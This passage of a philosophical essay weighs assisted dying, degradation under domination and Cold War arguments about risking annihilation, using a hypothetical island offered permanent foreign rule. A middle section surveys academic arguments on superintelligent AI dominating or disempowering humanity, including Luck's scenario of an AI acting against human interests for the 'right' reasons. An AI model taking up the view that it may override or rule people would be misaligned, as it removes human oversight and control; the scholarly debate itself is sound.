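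Another Kantian, Thomas Hill, takes a milder view. As Klampfer reports it, Hill holds that an ideal person values her life as a rational agent for its own sake, at least until it falls below a threshold of gross, irremediable and uncompensated pain. On this view, her worth still rules out choosing death because she is bored or expects slightly more pain than pleasure, but it does not require her to go on living no matter how much she suffers. Hill's threshold is vague, but it fits these patients better than a complete ban on dying to escape suffering.

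### When a person cannot keep both life and dignity

Velleman objects to a particular reason for dying, not to every choice of death. He thinks it may be right for a person to die if she can no longer keep both her life and her dignity. Dignity calls for respect, and we do not always show respect by preserving things. For example, honour guards destroy tattered flags, and librarians destroy tattered books.

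Velleman uses "dignity" to mean a person's rational nature, not a dignified bearing. Unbearable pain can destroy that nature by leaving her with no aim except relief, so that she falls apart as a person. He thinks dementia can cause suffering just as profound. He therefore agrees with Kamm that death may be right for a patient whose life is all pain, but for a different reason. Kamm thinks the pain is bad enough to overshadow the great value of being a person, while Velleman thinks it has already undermined the rational nature that respect would otherwise protect. In his reply to Kamm, he adds that once this has happened, the patient's interests may count as well.

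On Velleman's view, the decline that makes it right for the patient to die also makes her less able to choose, a condition he calls the twilight of her autonomy. She must take part in the decision, but she can no longer bear full responsibility for it. So he would sometimes permit a death while denying that it rests on a right of self-determination. He would not extend this exception to someone who reasons perfectly well and finds her life degrading. It would not cover the islanders either, because they could still reason and set themselves goals under foreign rule.

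The philosopher David Hershenov objects to the exception on different grounds. In *Death, Dignity and Degradation*, he argues that losing one's reason is not degrading. Babies have little or no reason, and nobody calls them undignified. We use the word for people who could respect their own value or other people's but fail to, such as an adult who misbehaves at a funeral. Hershenov suggests asking whether the person ought to be ashamed. The adult at the funeral should be, but we would not want a confused and incontinent patient to feel shame.

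To degrade someone, in Hershenov's view, is to treat her as if she had less value than she has. Slaves were degraded because they had human dignity and their owners treated them like farm animals. A disease doesn't treat anyone as having less value, and once it has destroyed a person's reason, she has little dignity left to offend. It also can't reduce the dignity she had before. Hershenov explains the tattered flag differently too. We use a flag to express our respect for a country, so we express that respect badly when we fly a tattered one.

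Hershenov accepts that death may be right for a patient in unbearable, untreatable pain. He objects only to choosing death in the belief that dementia would be undignified. He fears that this belief makes sick people ashamed and leads some to die earlier than they would otherwise have wished.

Hershenov's argument works best for a patient who has already lost the ability to reason. A patient in the early stages of dementia still has dignity, and Velleman says that help meant to spare her degradation need not wait until there is "nothing left to degrade". Hershenov can answer that an illness is still not an insult. But she may find nothing shameful in dementia and still not want to live without the abilities she considers essential to her life. The Philosophers' Brief relies on that reason for choosing death, and Hershenov's argument doesn't affect it.

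On his account, foreign rule is a clearer example of degradation than dementia, because the garrison would treat people who have full human dignity as its inferiors. Slavery likewise degraded slaves because they kept their dignity, but it does not follow that they would have been better off dead. The islanders could therefore be right that subjection degrades them and still have no good reason to prefer death.

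Cholbi defends Kant's duty of self-preservation but finds two "hopeless" situations in which it does not apply. In the first, a person has permanently lost her rational agency, as in severe dementia, and with it her dignity in Kant's sense. Cholbi concludes that someone with an early diagnosis has a right to arrange in advance for help in dying when she reaches that stage. She would be deciding what happens to what he calls her "practical remains". Cholbi holds that the duty to stay alive has lapsed because no dignity is left to violate, the same observation from which Hershenov infers that the condition is not degrading.

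Cholbi explains the second situation by comparing a pessimist with a nihilist. The pessimist still has goals but despairs of reaching them. If she chooses death to escape her frustration, she trades her rational agency for her welfare, and Cholbi agrees with Kant that this is wrong. The nihilist has permanently lost every goal that gave her a reason to live. She may still dislike pain and wish other people well. But she doesn't choose death for the sake of her welfare, so she isn't trading her worth for anything. The regress argument, which begins with a person's authority over her own goals, does not apply to her because she no longer has any.

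It seems harsh to permit death to someone who wants nothing but not to someone in agony who wants a great deal. The second exception would also be hard to apply, because a doctor would have to distinguish permanent nihilism from a depression that might lift. It would not cover the islanders, because they want their freedom badly enough to risk their lives for it. A Kantian islander would do better to cite Kant's remark that risking one's life against an enemy is not suicide.

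### How an option can harm people

Although nobody can enforce Kant's duty of self-preservation, Cholbi thinks that a law permitting assisted dying may tempt people to neglect it, just as offering alcohol might tempt a problem drinker. This objection assumes that people who choose assisted dying act wrongly, but Velleman has another argument that doesn't depend on that assumption.

In *Against the Right to Die* (1992) he argues that a right to die could harm some patients even if they never made mistakes and only those who would benefit from death chose it, because merely having an option can be bad for a person. He builds on work by the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the brief). For example, a night cashier is safer if he cannot open the safe, since robbers have less to gain by threatening him. Similarly, once you are invited to dinner,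 you can no longer stay at home without turning someone down. You may be glad to accept and still wish you had not been invited.

Velleman thinks the most important thing a sick person loses when she is given the option of death is the possibility of staying alive by default. People ordinarily take one another's existence as a given, but once she can choose death, they may see her survival as a choice and ask her to justify it. She may find this hard in a culture that admires independence. Her relatives may be exhausted or short of money, and even if they say nothing, she will guess what they think. Their company may be most of what makes her life worth living, and she may fear losing it if she cannot explain why she goes on. She could then be right to choose death, even though she would have been better off without the option.

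Velleman compares the right to die to the right to duel in a society obsessed with honour. Where duelling is legal, a man who refuses a challenge looks like a coward, so he has a reason to fight. Outlawing duels removes that reason. Velleman denies that his argument is paternalistic. He wants to stop other people from harming the patient by offering her the choice to die, and he does not distrust her judgement.

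The brief anticipates a version of this worry. It says that dying people have a right to hear what their families feel and to act on it, and that the criminal law puts more pressure on them than any relative does. That is a good answer for a patient who firmly wants to die, but it doesn't help one who would have been happiest if the subject had never come up.

Velleman concedes that his argument about options would not defeat a moral right to end one's life, if there were one. The right to refuse treatment exposes some patients to the same pressure, but we accept that harm because nobody may treat them by force. His argument therefore depends on his other paper, where he denies that there is a general right to choose death. Someone who rejects that paper can accept everything he says about pressure and conclude only that the law should protect people from it.

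### The German judgment of 2020

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) took that position in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 26 February 2020* (2020), which declared section 217 of the Criminal Code void. Since December 2015, the section had made it a crime, punishable by up to three years in prison, to offer help with suicide as a "professionalised service", meaning on a recurring basis, whether or not for profit. Relatives and others close to the person who wanted to die were exempt if they did not themselves provide such a service. Seriously ill people, doctors, lawyers and associations that offered such help had challenged the section in court.

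The court derived a right to a self-determined death from human dignity. Its reasoning was roughly this:

1. The German constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and dignity includes a person's ability to determine her own life and take responsibility for it.
2. The state therefore may not force her into a way of living that she cannot reconcile with her idea of who she is.
3. No decision has more to do with her identity than whether to go on living, so she has a right to end her life.
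4. Since many people can use this right only with help, it includes the freedom to seek help from others and to accept it if they offer.

The judges also considered the Kantian objection that a person who ends her life destroys the basis of her own dignity. They agreed that dignity depends on being alive, but saw a freely chosen death as a last expression of the autonomy that dignity protects, not a violation of dignity. Velleman would say that they confused a person's worth with her choices. The judgment does not refute him, because the court was deciding what the state must respect, not whether it is right to choose death.

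The court refused to limit the right to people with a serious or incurable illness, or to any stage of life. If the state accepted some reasons for dying and not others, it would be judging people's motives by its own standard. The constitution leaves that standard to each person, who therefore does not have to explain or justify the decision. The ruling thus avoids the brief's difficulty about healthy people. It also gives a German adult who would rather die than live under a foreign garrison the same right as a cancer patient.

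However, the state must make sure that the decision is free. The court set four conditions:

- No acute mental disorder is distorting the person's will.
- She has all the relevant information, including the alternatives to suicide.
- She is not under undue influence or pressure.
- Her decision is lasting and has some inner stability.

The evidence explains why the court insisted on these conditions. Expert witnesses said that 80 to 90 percent of people who survive an unpremeditated suicide attempt later regard the decision as a mistake. They also said that about 90 percent of those who die by suicide have a psychological condition, most often depression, and that depression limits the capacity to consent in about 20 to 25 percent of cases. Many people who want to die change their minds when someone explains their situation and the alternatives.

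These figures support checks and delay, but they do not show that nobody can make such a decision freely. The court's main complaint about section 217 was that it in effect treated every wish for professional help as unfree. The judges accepted that parliament had a legitimate aim, but thought the ban went too far because it left people with no realistic way to use their right. Few doctors were willing to help, and in large parts of Germany their professional codes forbade it.

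The state may still require advice and information, improve palliative care, and use the criminal law against kinds of assisted suicide that endanger people's freedom to decide, provided that help remains available in practice. It may not ban assistance merely to keep the number of suicides low or because most citizens disapprove. Nobody, including a doctor, has to help. In July 2023 the German parliament rejected two competing bills to regulate assisted suicide.

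The court also took Velleman's worry about pressure seriously. It admitted there was no proof that assisted suicide services put pressure on old and ill people, but it found the danger plausible. Experts told it that in Oregon health insurance did not cover some treatments for terminal illness but could pay for assisted suicide. The judges said that parliament may, and must, act against social influences that make people feel they have to explain why they do not want to die. But one of the men who brought the case said that an association's promise of help had enabled him to accept his illness and not end his life at once. The option can evidently harm some people and comfort others, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

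### What makes the individual case persuasive

A person who wants to die has a stronger claim against interference than to a permission or a power to authorise. Velleman thinks that many such choices are wrong, yet even he is not sure that he would use force to prevent one for that reason alone. The claim is most convincing when four things are true:

1. There is one chooser. Nobody has to combine her wishes with other people's to find out what she wants.
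2. The only life at stake is her own. Her family may suffer badly from her death, but none of them dies with her, and anyone who helps does so willingly.
3. Her will is settled. She has wanted this for some time, and she still wants it after learning about the alternatives.
4. She is competent. She understands what she is choosing, and neither illness nor pressure from others is deciding for her.

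The 751 adults on the island can meet the third and fourth conditions if they deliberate well. They meet the first only if a people can choose as a person does. They do not meet the second, because the 249 children would die with them.

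## What makes a life degraded, and how well people judge it in advance

The islanders think foreign rule would degrade them, although it would leave them fed, healthy and safe. A patient who dreads dementia may also call her future degraded, and so may one who expects nothing but pain. These are different complaints, and not all of them make death a sensible response.

### Three complaints about a life

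The simplest complaint about a degraded life is that it is bad for the person who lives it. If a dying man has pain that no drug relieves and nothing good to look forward to, each further week makes his life worse as a whole, so an earlier death would be better for him.

A second complaint is that the life lacks something other than welfare, such as reason, honour or independence. Imagine a retired judge with dementia who enjoys her garden, her lunch and her granddaughter's visits. Before she fell ill, she thought this would be a humiliating way to end. She may have been right that she would lose something important, but her days are still good for her, and death would end them without restoring her reason. Similarly, a man who grew rich by informing on his friends may live pleasantly but without honour, and dying would not make him honourable.

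The third complaint is that the person lives under a master. An enslaved tutor in ancient Rome might eat well, be fond of his pupils and never be whipped, but his owner could still sell him at any time. Death would end the ownership, but it would not make him free.

Only the first complaint implies, on its own, that death would be better for the person. The others can make death better too, for example if the tutor's fear of being sold ruins every day for him. Some philosophers also count reason and independence as parts of a good life, whatever the person feels about them. On that view, the judge's life has become less good for her, but it can still be far better than death.

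People may still choose death because of the second or third complaint. The Philosophers' Brief defended patients who think living on would disfigure their lives. Such a patient need not believe she would be better off dead. She may be giving up something good for her because she cares more about something else. But the islanders cannot argue that having the outside power as their master is enough to make death better for them.

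### Domination by a kind master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has given the most influential modern account of what is wrong with having a master. He belongs to the republican tradition, which holds that a person is free only if nobody dominates her. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes his definition that one party dominates another to the extent that it could interfere arbitrarily in some of the other's choices.

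Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the person interfering to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. A tax law can therefore restrict citizens without dominating them, if they can contest it and the government has to answer. Pettit compares a master who never interferes to a rider who lets a horse go wherever it likes. The horse is still not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

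Pettit also proposes an "eyeball test" of freedom. Free citizens can look one another in the eye because none of them needs to flatter or fear the others. An islander who takes care to laugh at the governor's jokes would fail the test, even if the governor never punished anyone.

Sparrow applies this account to artificial intelligence. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, said that if computers got control and people were lucky, "they might decide to keep us as pets". Many researchers have since asked how to make sure that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than humans in almost every field, would be friendly. Sparrow thinks that friendliness would not be enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

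1. People should want to be free, and they are free only if nobody dominates them.
2. A being dominates people if it can interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if it never wants to.
3. A superintelligent AI could defeat human attempts to limit its power.
4. So it would dominate people, however friendly it was.
5. People therefore have a strong reason to stop research that might create one.

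Sparrow considers several ways people might stay free under a superintelligence. The AI might interfere only when this was good for people, but it would still be a dictator, even if a benevolent one. It might act as an executive, asking people what they want and then carrying it out, as governments do. Sparrow replies that citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening but could not overthrow a superintelligence. Its builders might give it a lasting wish to serve humanity, but he says it could still harm people if it wanted to. People would stay free only if the AI were unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. Making its motives permanent would also make permanent any mistake its builders had made about what those interests were.

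### Does a master need a will?

Domination in Pettit's sense requires someone who could decide to interfere, so a volcano that could destroy an island does not dominate the islanders. This matters for an AI that controls people's surroundings without giving them orders. A forum essay, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, points out that humans obey the laws of physics without being coerced by them. It argues that people in a world run by a superintelligence could likewise make decisions that were truly their own. But a superintelligence could presumably change its arrangements, whereas nobody can change the laws of physics. If so, people would depend on the superintelligence's decisions.

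The AI would not have to be conscious to dominate people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI systems learn complex strategic behaviour whether or not they have subjective experience. It seems enough that the system chooses between courses of action and could choose to override people. If it had no will even in this limited sense, whoever controlled it might be the master instead.

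Sparrow suspects that an AI designed so that it could never want to harm people might not count as an agent at all. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that a decent person cannot form the desire to torture a child for fun but is still an agent. So a guardian could have enormous power and be unable to misuse it. Sparrow's wording implies that people would be free under such a guardian. But Luck also quotes a later definition from Pettit, under which interference is arbitrary if it is "uncontrolled by the person on the receiving end". By that definition, even a perfectly reliable guardian dominates people who have no control over it. The islanders could accept Sparrow's version if they feared only abuse, but they also want to make their own laws, and even the most trustworthy governor would not give them that power.

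### Would consent or a power of removal help?

Some power over other people is harmless because they have agreed to it. The philosopher Amy Allen gives the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. It would be odd to say the coach disempowers them. But the players can also leave. If they had signed up for life and no court would ever release them, the coach would be their master even though they had consented at the start. Consent seems to prevent domination only as long as people can withdraw it.

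If every adult islander voted to accept the offer, the outside power might not wrong those adults by ruling them, since they would have authorised its rule, but they would still have a master.

Letting the islanders dismiss the governor in an ordinary election looks like a better remedy, because he would then have to take their interests seriously. But they must be able to use that power. Permission to remove him by fighting a war that might kill everyone would leave them roughly where they started. One citizen also cannot overthrow a government alone, so her protection depends on whether enough others would join her. Few people are wholly free of domination by this standard, even in a good democracy. Pettit allows for this by treating freedom from domination as a matter of degree, and permanent foreign rule with no appeal would be a severe case of domination.

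### Might domination be acceptable?

Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people and asks whether that would be so bad. He argues by comparison with God, understood as an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good being. Nobody could overthrow God or look God in the eye as an equal. If Sparrow's reasoning is sound, it seems that people should also want God not to exist, and Luck expects many readers to resist that conclusion.

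Luck then imagines two futures. In both, humans use a friendly AI to transform themselves, grow decadent, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten their luxuries. In the first, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, the AI is able to act against human interests and stops the attacks. The second future is better, although humans have a master in it. Luck concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximal freedom, which allows for a dominator that interferes only when it is right to do so. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should dominate their children as little as they can, but that removing their power altogether would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

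The story of the aliens shows that it can be right to limit some people's freedom for the sake of others, and Sparrow can accept this. It doesn't show that those people lose nothing. Sparrow even allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Parents are an imperfect comparison, because their power fades as the child grows up. The comparison with God is imperfect too, because finding that one has a ruler is different from deciding to build one. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024), in *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how such an AI works, and even more problematic if they don't.

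### Powerless people who live well

Sparrow's word "pets" covers several losses that can occur separately. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2025) distinguishes three. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation is the loss of people's capacity to build good lives, with food, shelter, friends and meaningful things to do. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the direction of civilisation.

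He describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy. The AI systems might leave the Earth alone because they care a little about people, or because human weapons make it too risky to take. People could then build a flourishing society and still have no say in what happened almost everywhere else.

The offer to the islanders involves domination and a local kind of disenfranchisement but very little incapacitation, so it is very hard to show that their lives would be bad for them. The islanders could argue this much more simply if a garrison closed the clinics.

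In Bales's view, which of these losses an AI takeover would bring depends on the AI systems' goals. A system whose goal was to advise on one stock trade within the next minute would have little reason to control humanity. One whose goal was to make as much money as possible, without limit, might take everything people need. The argument that AI systems would rule people directly also depends on their being strong enough to control humans, while still having some use for human labour or some reason to guard against human resistance, and on force serving them better than trade. Bales thought the arguments for the most radical kinds of disempowerment were speculative and the question was unsettled.

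*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that people might lose power permanently and still live very well. Factory-farmed animals suffer as a by-product of a process that is useful to farmers. A mature superintelligence would have no such use for people, so it would have no reason to run a process that made them suffer. Keeping them in comfort would take almost none of its resources, so even a slight concern for their welfare could be enough for it to do so.

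People who commented on the essay doubted that an AI's slight concern for humans was safe to rely on. One thought that if the AI valued humans even a little less, they would die out. Another took up an analogy about building a shell of machines around the sun. Leaving a gap to light the Earth would use about the same share of the builder's resources as a couple of dollars is of a billionaire's wealth, and billionaires do not hand you a couple of dollars. The essay's author replied that humanity as a whole is far more noticeable than any one person who wants money, and that saving it would take few resources.

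The essay does not present this future as a happy ending, since humanity would lose nearly all the resources it might otherwise have had. But if the essay is right that people in this future would be comfortable, they would have no complaint of the first kind. They would still have Pettit's complaint, because their comfort would last only as long as the AI kept caring about them.

### When a life under a master is worth a risk of death

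Sparrow asks people to give up the benefits of superintelligence, not to die for their freedom. The islanders are considering a far greater sacrifice, since they would be risking their lives. But a risk of death is easier to justify than death itself, so they might be able to justify the risk even if foreign rule were not worse than death.

Consider one adult islander and, for now, only her own welfare. Let *F* be how good the rest of her life would be for her in freedom, and *S* how good it would be under foreign rule. Count death as zero. Resistance gives her a 70 percent chance of *F*, so on average it is better for her if

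0.7 × *F* > *S*.

Suppose *F* is 100 and *S* is 60. Resistance is then worth 70 to her and submission 60, so she does better by taking the risk. But 60 is far above zero, so killing herself to escape foreign rule would be a terrible mistake. If *S* is 80, she should accept the offer. For any risk of death *p*, the break-even point is *S* = (1 − *p*) × *F*. A 1 percent risk could therefore be worth taking to avoid a fairly small loss.

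So the islanders need to claim only that foreign rule would take away at least 30 percent of what makes life good for each of them, not that life under the garrison would be worse than death. That is still a lot to lose through domination alone, since they would keep their health, their families and most of their daily lives. An islander could say that governing herself matters more to her than all of those. This strengthens her case only because she has a 70 percent chance of living and staying free, since she would not govern herself if she died either.

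The calculation leaves out the other 999 people, including the children. It also depends on *S*, which she has to estimate before she has lived under foreign rule.

### What patients expect, and what they report

Health economists ask a very similar question to measure how bad an illness is. In a "standard gamble", they ask people how great a risk of death they would accept for a chance of a cure. The people who answer are often healthy, and research on patients gives some idea of how far to trust such answers.

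Rubin and colleagues (2016), in *States worse than death among hospitalized patients with serious illnesses*, interviewed 180 patients at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania. All were at least 60 and had advanced cancer, serious heart failure or severe lung disease, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette. The researchers described a series of conditions, and patients could rate each as worse than death, neither better nor worse, or a little, somewhat or much better.

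Advisory Board's *What's worse than death?* (2016) reported that about 70 percent of patients rated incontinence of bowel and bladder as equal to death or worse, and about as many said the same of depending on a breathing machine. More than half said the same of being unable to get out of bed, being confused all the time, living on a feeding tube or needing constant care. But Live Science's *What's Worse Than Death?* noted that fewer than 5 percent thought being in a wheelchair was worse than death. More than three-quarters thought constant moderate pain was better than death. Many of these patients seem to have feared losing control and independence more than pain, which fits the second complaint better than the first.

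In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post for CHIBE, a research centre at the university, Rubin advised against taking the ratings literally, because most of the patients were not in the conditions they were rating. People struggle to predict how they will feel, and they may adapt to things they once thought intolerable. A question about a single symptom also makes people focus on it and forget the rest of life. Some patients may have pictured incontinence as one nuisance, and others as part of a general collapse.

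The wording of such questions can change the answers a good deal. *Does context matter?* asked people in Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom to value health states described by a standard questionnaire. Without further context, their answers put 15.5, 5.3 and 12.2 percent of the states below death, respectively. When people were told that the patient had three months to live and limited support, the figures rose to 32.5, 14.7 and 24.6 percent.

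People living with a condition that others dread often report a better life than outsiders expect. People with locked-in syndrome are awake and can think clearly but can hardly move or speak, and many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. Ninety-one (54 percent) replied, and 65 gave answers complete enough to analyse.

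Each patient rated her present well-being on a scale from −5, the worst period of her life, to +5, the best period of her life before the syndrome. Forty-seven of the 65, or 72 percent, chose zero or above, which the researchers counted as happy. Those 47 had a median rating of +3, and the other 18 had a median of −4. Only four of the 59 who answered a question about euthanasia said they wanted it.

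There are good reasons to think these figures too cheerful:

- The unhappiest patients may not have replied, and those who left the questions about quality of life blank had more pain.
- Members of an association may be less isolated than other patients.
- Carers helped to fill in the forms, so some patients may have hesitated to complain.
- All the patients had lived with the syndrome for more than a year. Those who had lived with it longer tended to be happier, but this may be partly because unhappy patients die sooner.
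- About 70 percent had recovered some movement in their limbs, and 55 percent some speech.

At least one bias may work the other way. People with serious disabilities sometimes remember their earlier lives as better than they were, which would make their present lives look worse on this scale.

Selection alone cannot explain the result. Even if all 103 other members had been unhappy, 47 out of 168, or 28 percent, would still have rated themselves happy in a condition that many outsiders imagine as a living death. The true share is at least 28 percent and probably below 72 percent.

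In a later study, *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015) compared answers that 39 patients gave in both 2007 and 2013. Nearly 75 percent reported a stable or better quality of life, according to the summary in *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, and how disabled they were at the start did not predict how they felt six years later. Patients who had died could not take part, but selective replies can't easily explain stability in the same 39 people. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, also note that studies find patients' quality of life to be better than carers and relatives assume.

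None of these researchers compared people's forecasts before they fell ill with the same people's reports afterwards. The American patients also rated different conditions from the one the French patients had. Still, the evidence suggests that people tend to be too gloomy about severe disability. An islander who thinks she could never be content under the garrison may be making a similar mistake, although nobody has shown that people adapt to a master as they adapt to paralysis.

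### Does later contentment settle the matter?

Suppose a woman thinks life with locked-in syndrome would be worthless, then develops it, and five years later says she is happy. On one view, she has found out that she was wrong, because she expected to be miserable and is not. She is also now judging from experience rather than imagination.

On the other view, her contentment may be part of what has gone wrong. People who cannot have something often stop wanting it, and philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. The usual example is the contented slave. If he no longer minds having an owner, we don't conclude that slavery was fine for him, and we may think it has damaged even his idea of what he could ask for.

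Whether later happiness counts against an earlier judgement depends on what the judgement was about. If the woman expected to feel wretched every day, her later happiness is strong evidence that she was wrong. If she objected to depending on others for everything, her happiness doesn't prove her wrong, because she does depend on them. The retired judge with dementia may be content, but she has still lost her reason. A cheerful islander would still be just as subject to the outside power. This is a problem for Sparrow's use of the eyeball test, because he assumes that people usually have an accurate sense of whether others dominate them. If the islanders grew used to the garrison, they might look its officers in the eye and feel like equals even though the officers had kept all their powers.

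It also matters how the person came to be content. She may have learned, for instance, that conversation, music and her children still give her pleasure, or she may have changed her standards. Bruno and colleagues suggest that the happy patients had succeeded in "recalibrating, reprioritising and reorienting their needs and values", while the unhappy ones could not let go of the values they had before. Changing one's values can be a sensible response to new circumstances. People do it when they have children or grow old, and nobody takes it as proof that they are damaged. The healthy woman's values had also adapted to her circumstances, so she is not obviously the more impartial judge.

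People's contentment is weaker evidence that their lives aren't degraded when someone else benefits from it. Nobody gains power over a locked-in patient by persuading her to be happy, and she can still reason about her situation. A foreign garrison benefits when the islanders are content, and it may control their schools and newspapers. The islanders' contentment would therefore be weaker evidence than the patient's, but it should still count for something. If opponents of foreign rule treated misery as proof of degradation and happiness as even stronger proof, nothing the islanders said could count against that view.

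The French survey gives another reason not to read too much into contentment. Only half of the happy patients, and 14 percent of the unhappy ones, wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Bruno and colleagues admit that this complicates what the happy patients meant. A person can find her life good now and still not want anyone to go to great lengths to prolong it. Conversely, in an earlier study cited in the survey, four of seven long-term patients had had suicidal thoughts, but all seven wanted the treatment that kept them alive.

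### A condition can end, but death cannot

Bruno and colleagues recommend a moratorium on requests to die from people who have recently become locked in, because a patient who waits can still choose to die later. They estimate that a patient's well-being may take up to a year to settle after rehabilitation, and argue that nobody can know before then that her suffering is irreversible. They add that new technology, such as a device that turns brain signals into messages, might improve her life. Germany's constitutional court had a similar reason for requiring that a decision to die be lasting.

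The chance that conditions will change later can also alter the islander's calculation. With *F* at 100 and *S* at 60, resistance was worth 70 to her and submission 60. Now suppose there is an even chance that foreign rule ends halfway through her remaining life. If it does, she gets 30 from the first half and 50 from the second, or 80 in all. Submission is then worth the average of 60 and 80, which is 70, the same as resistance.

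But she loses little by waiting only if she can still choose later. Someone in the early stages of dementia may lose the ability to decide if she waits to see how bad it gets. If the islanders give up their weapons, they may never have another 70 percent chance of freedom. Foreign rule is also permanent under the original offer, so there is no hope of release. In real life, people would have to predict whether it would last, and conquerors who promise to rule for ever often don't. A superintelligent AI that nobody could remove might come closer to ruling for ever, and submission would then be nearly as hard to undo as death.

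## Risking annihilation to avoid subjection: the Cold War argument

By the mid-1950s the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and a war between them might have killed most of humanity. Western writers argued about whether it would be worse to live under Soviet rule or die resisting it, under the slogans "better dead than red" and "better red than dead". Unlike the islanders, these writers did not know how likely either disaster was, and they disagreed about whether Soviet rule, once established, would ever end.

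### Russell's case for survival

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had no sympathy for communism. Before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, he seemed willing, at least in private, to coerce it into accepting international control of atomic energy. Bone's *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s* shows that his outlook then changed slowly. In "Man's Peril", a broadcast just before Christmas 1954, Russell asked both sides to put their common humanity above the "titanic struggle between Communism and anti-Communism".

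Russell thought people had always made war as wickedly as they knew how, so he did not consider the bomb more wicked than earlier weapons. He did think that war could no longer achieve its ends, because neither side could win in any substantial sense. If so, the West could not save its freedom by fighting. But in December 1955 he still credited nuclear weapons on both sides with keeping the peace. He came to favour giving them up unilaterally only in the later 1950s.

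By 1958 Russell held that communist rule over the whole world would be bad, but a lesser evil than nuclear war, because a tyranny may soften or fall while extinction is permanent. He had also become a little more hopeful about the Soviet Union. He had written in one essay that Russia might possibly become more liberal, and when he revised it for a book in 1956, he wrote that there were signs that it would.

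Another argument for his conclusion appeals to liberty. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, sets it out and cites a reply by Russell for comparison. Under Soviet rule, people who preferred death could still choose it, but a nuclear war would give no such choice to people who preferred to live under Soviet rule. So someone who cares above all about liberty has a reason to think the war worse.

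This is a good reply to people who say they would rather be dead than subject to a master. But the islanders want a 70 percent chance of living in freedom, not death, and foreign rule would deny them that chance even if it left each of them free to end her own life.

### Hook's replies

Sidney Hook, an American philosopher and former Marxist who had become a fierce anti-communist, attacked Russell's position in "Foreign Policy for Survival", published in the American magazine *New Leader* in April 1958. The two men exchanged further articles in May and July. Hook was still making the case four years later in *The Cold War and the West* (Arendt, Hook and colleagues, 1962), a symposium in the magazine *Partisan Review*. His contribution makes several distinct arguments.

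Hook called it "patently absurd" to think that the West had to either fight a nuclear war or surrender, since it was doing neither at the time. The balance of terror might last until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. He also doubted that surrender would keep people alive, and warned that the West might end up "both Red and Dead".

Hook next argued that people who are willing to risk death may escape both death and subjection. He thought the Soviet leaders did not want a war, because they believed they could win without one. They would start one only if they expected an easy victory, and they could not be sure that their own people, or the nations they held captive, would stay loyal. He concluded that there would be no all-out war as long as the West remained strong.

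That reasoning covers only wars started on purpose, which a nation's willingness to die might deter. McMahan lists other ways deterrence could lead to war. One side might mistake a radar fault or other false alarm for an attack, and false alarms were disturbingly frequent. Each side's ability to destroy the other's missiles gave both a reason to strike first. The example of the nuclear powers encouraged other countries to build bombs, and decades of mutual threats sustained fear and hatred.

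Hook was also pessimistic about resistance after a surrender. A communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any region that sheltered resistance fighters. People who had disarmed because they believed no one could survive a refusal would then hand over the fighters for the same reason. If Hook was right, Russell could not count on a revolt to end the tyranny, though the regime might still soften from within.

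Finally, Hook rejected survival "at *any* moral cost". Some opponents said that words such as "right" and "wrong" mean nothing if nobody survives to use them. He replied that, by that reasoning, any bestial conduct would be permissible in the rush for the lifeboats once a ship seems lost.

Hook was right that moral limits still apply when everyone is about to die, but Russell did not need to deny this. He could hold that humanity's survival justifies submitting to a tyrant without holding that it justifies everything. The lifeboat example also supports Hook's opponents more than it supports him. The rush for the boats is wrong because people sacrifice others to save themselves. A government that fights a nuclear war for its own freedom also sacrifices others, many of them in countries that have no part in the conflict.

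### Courage, sacrifice and mass death

Hook thought advocates of surrender mocked the people who had died fighting Hitler. Those dead could ask why they had to die resisting an evil that their successors found tolerable. He also compared the West's situation with that of the Jews who fought against hopeless odds in the Warsaw Ghetto.

Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* found the slogan "better to die on one's feet than to live on one's knees" horribly unsuitable for nuclear war. Past communities that fought to the death faced their killers and could answer cruelty with bravery. Someone who dies in a few seconds along with millions of others has no chance to be brave or cowardly. The writer feared that heroic language about nuclear war would lead people to accept that it might happen, and so make it more likely.

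This point about how people would die is convincing, but they could still show courage earlier, when they decided whether to resist. The islanders might think hard about the danger and vote bravely, even if a single explosion later killed them all. Their courage would not show that they had voted well. *Red or Dead?*, a 1963 editorial in the Canadian Journal of Theology, asked whether someone who goes on working and witnessing through poverty and oppression might be braver than someone who rushes to his death in a ruined world.

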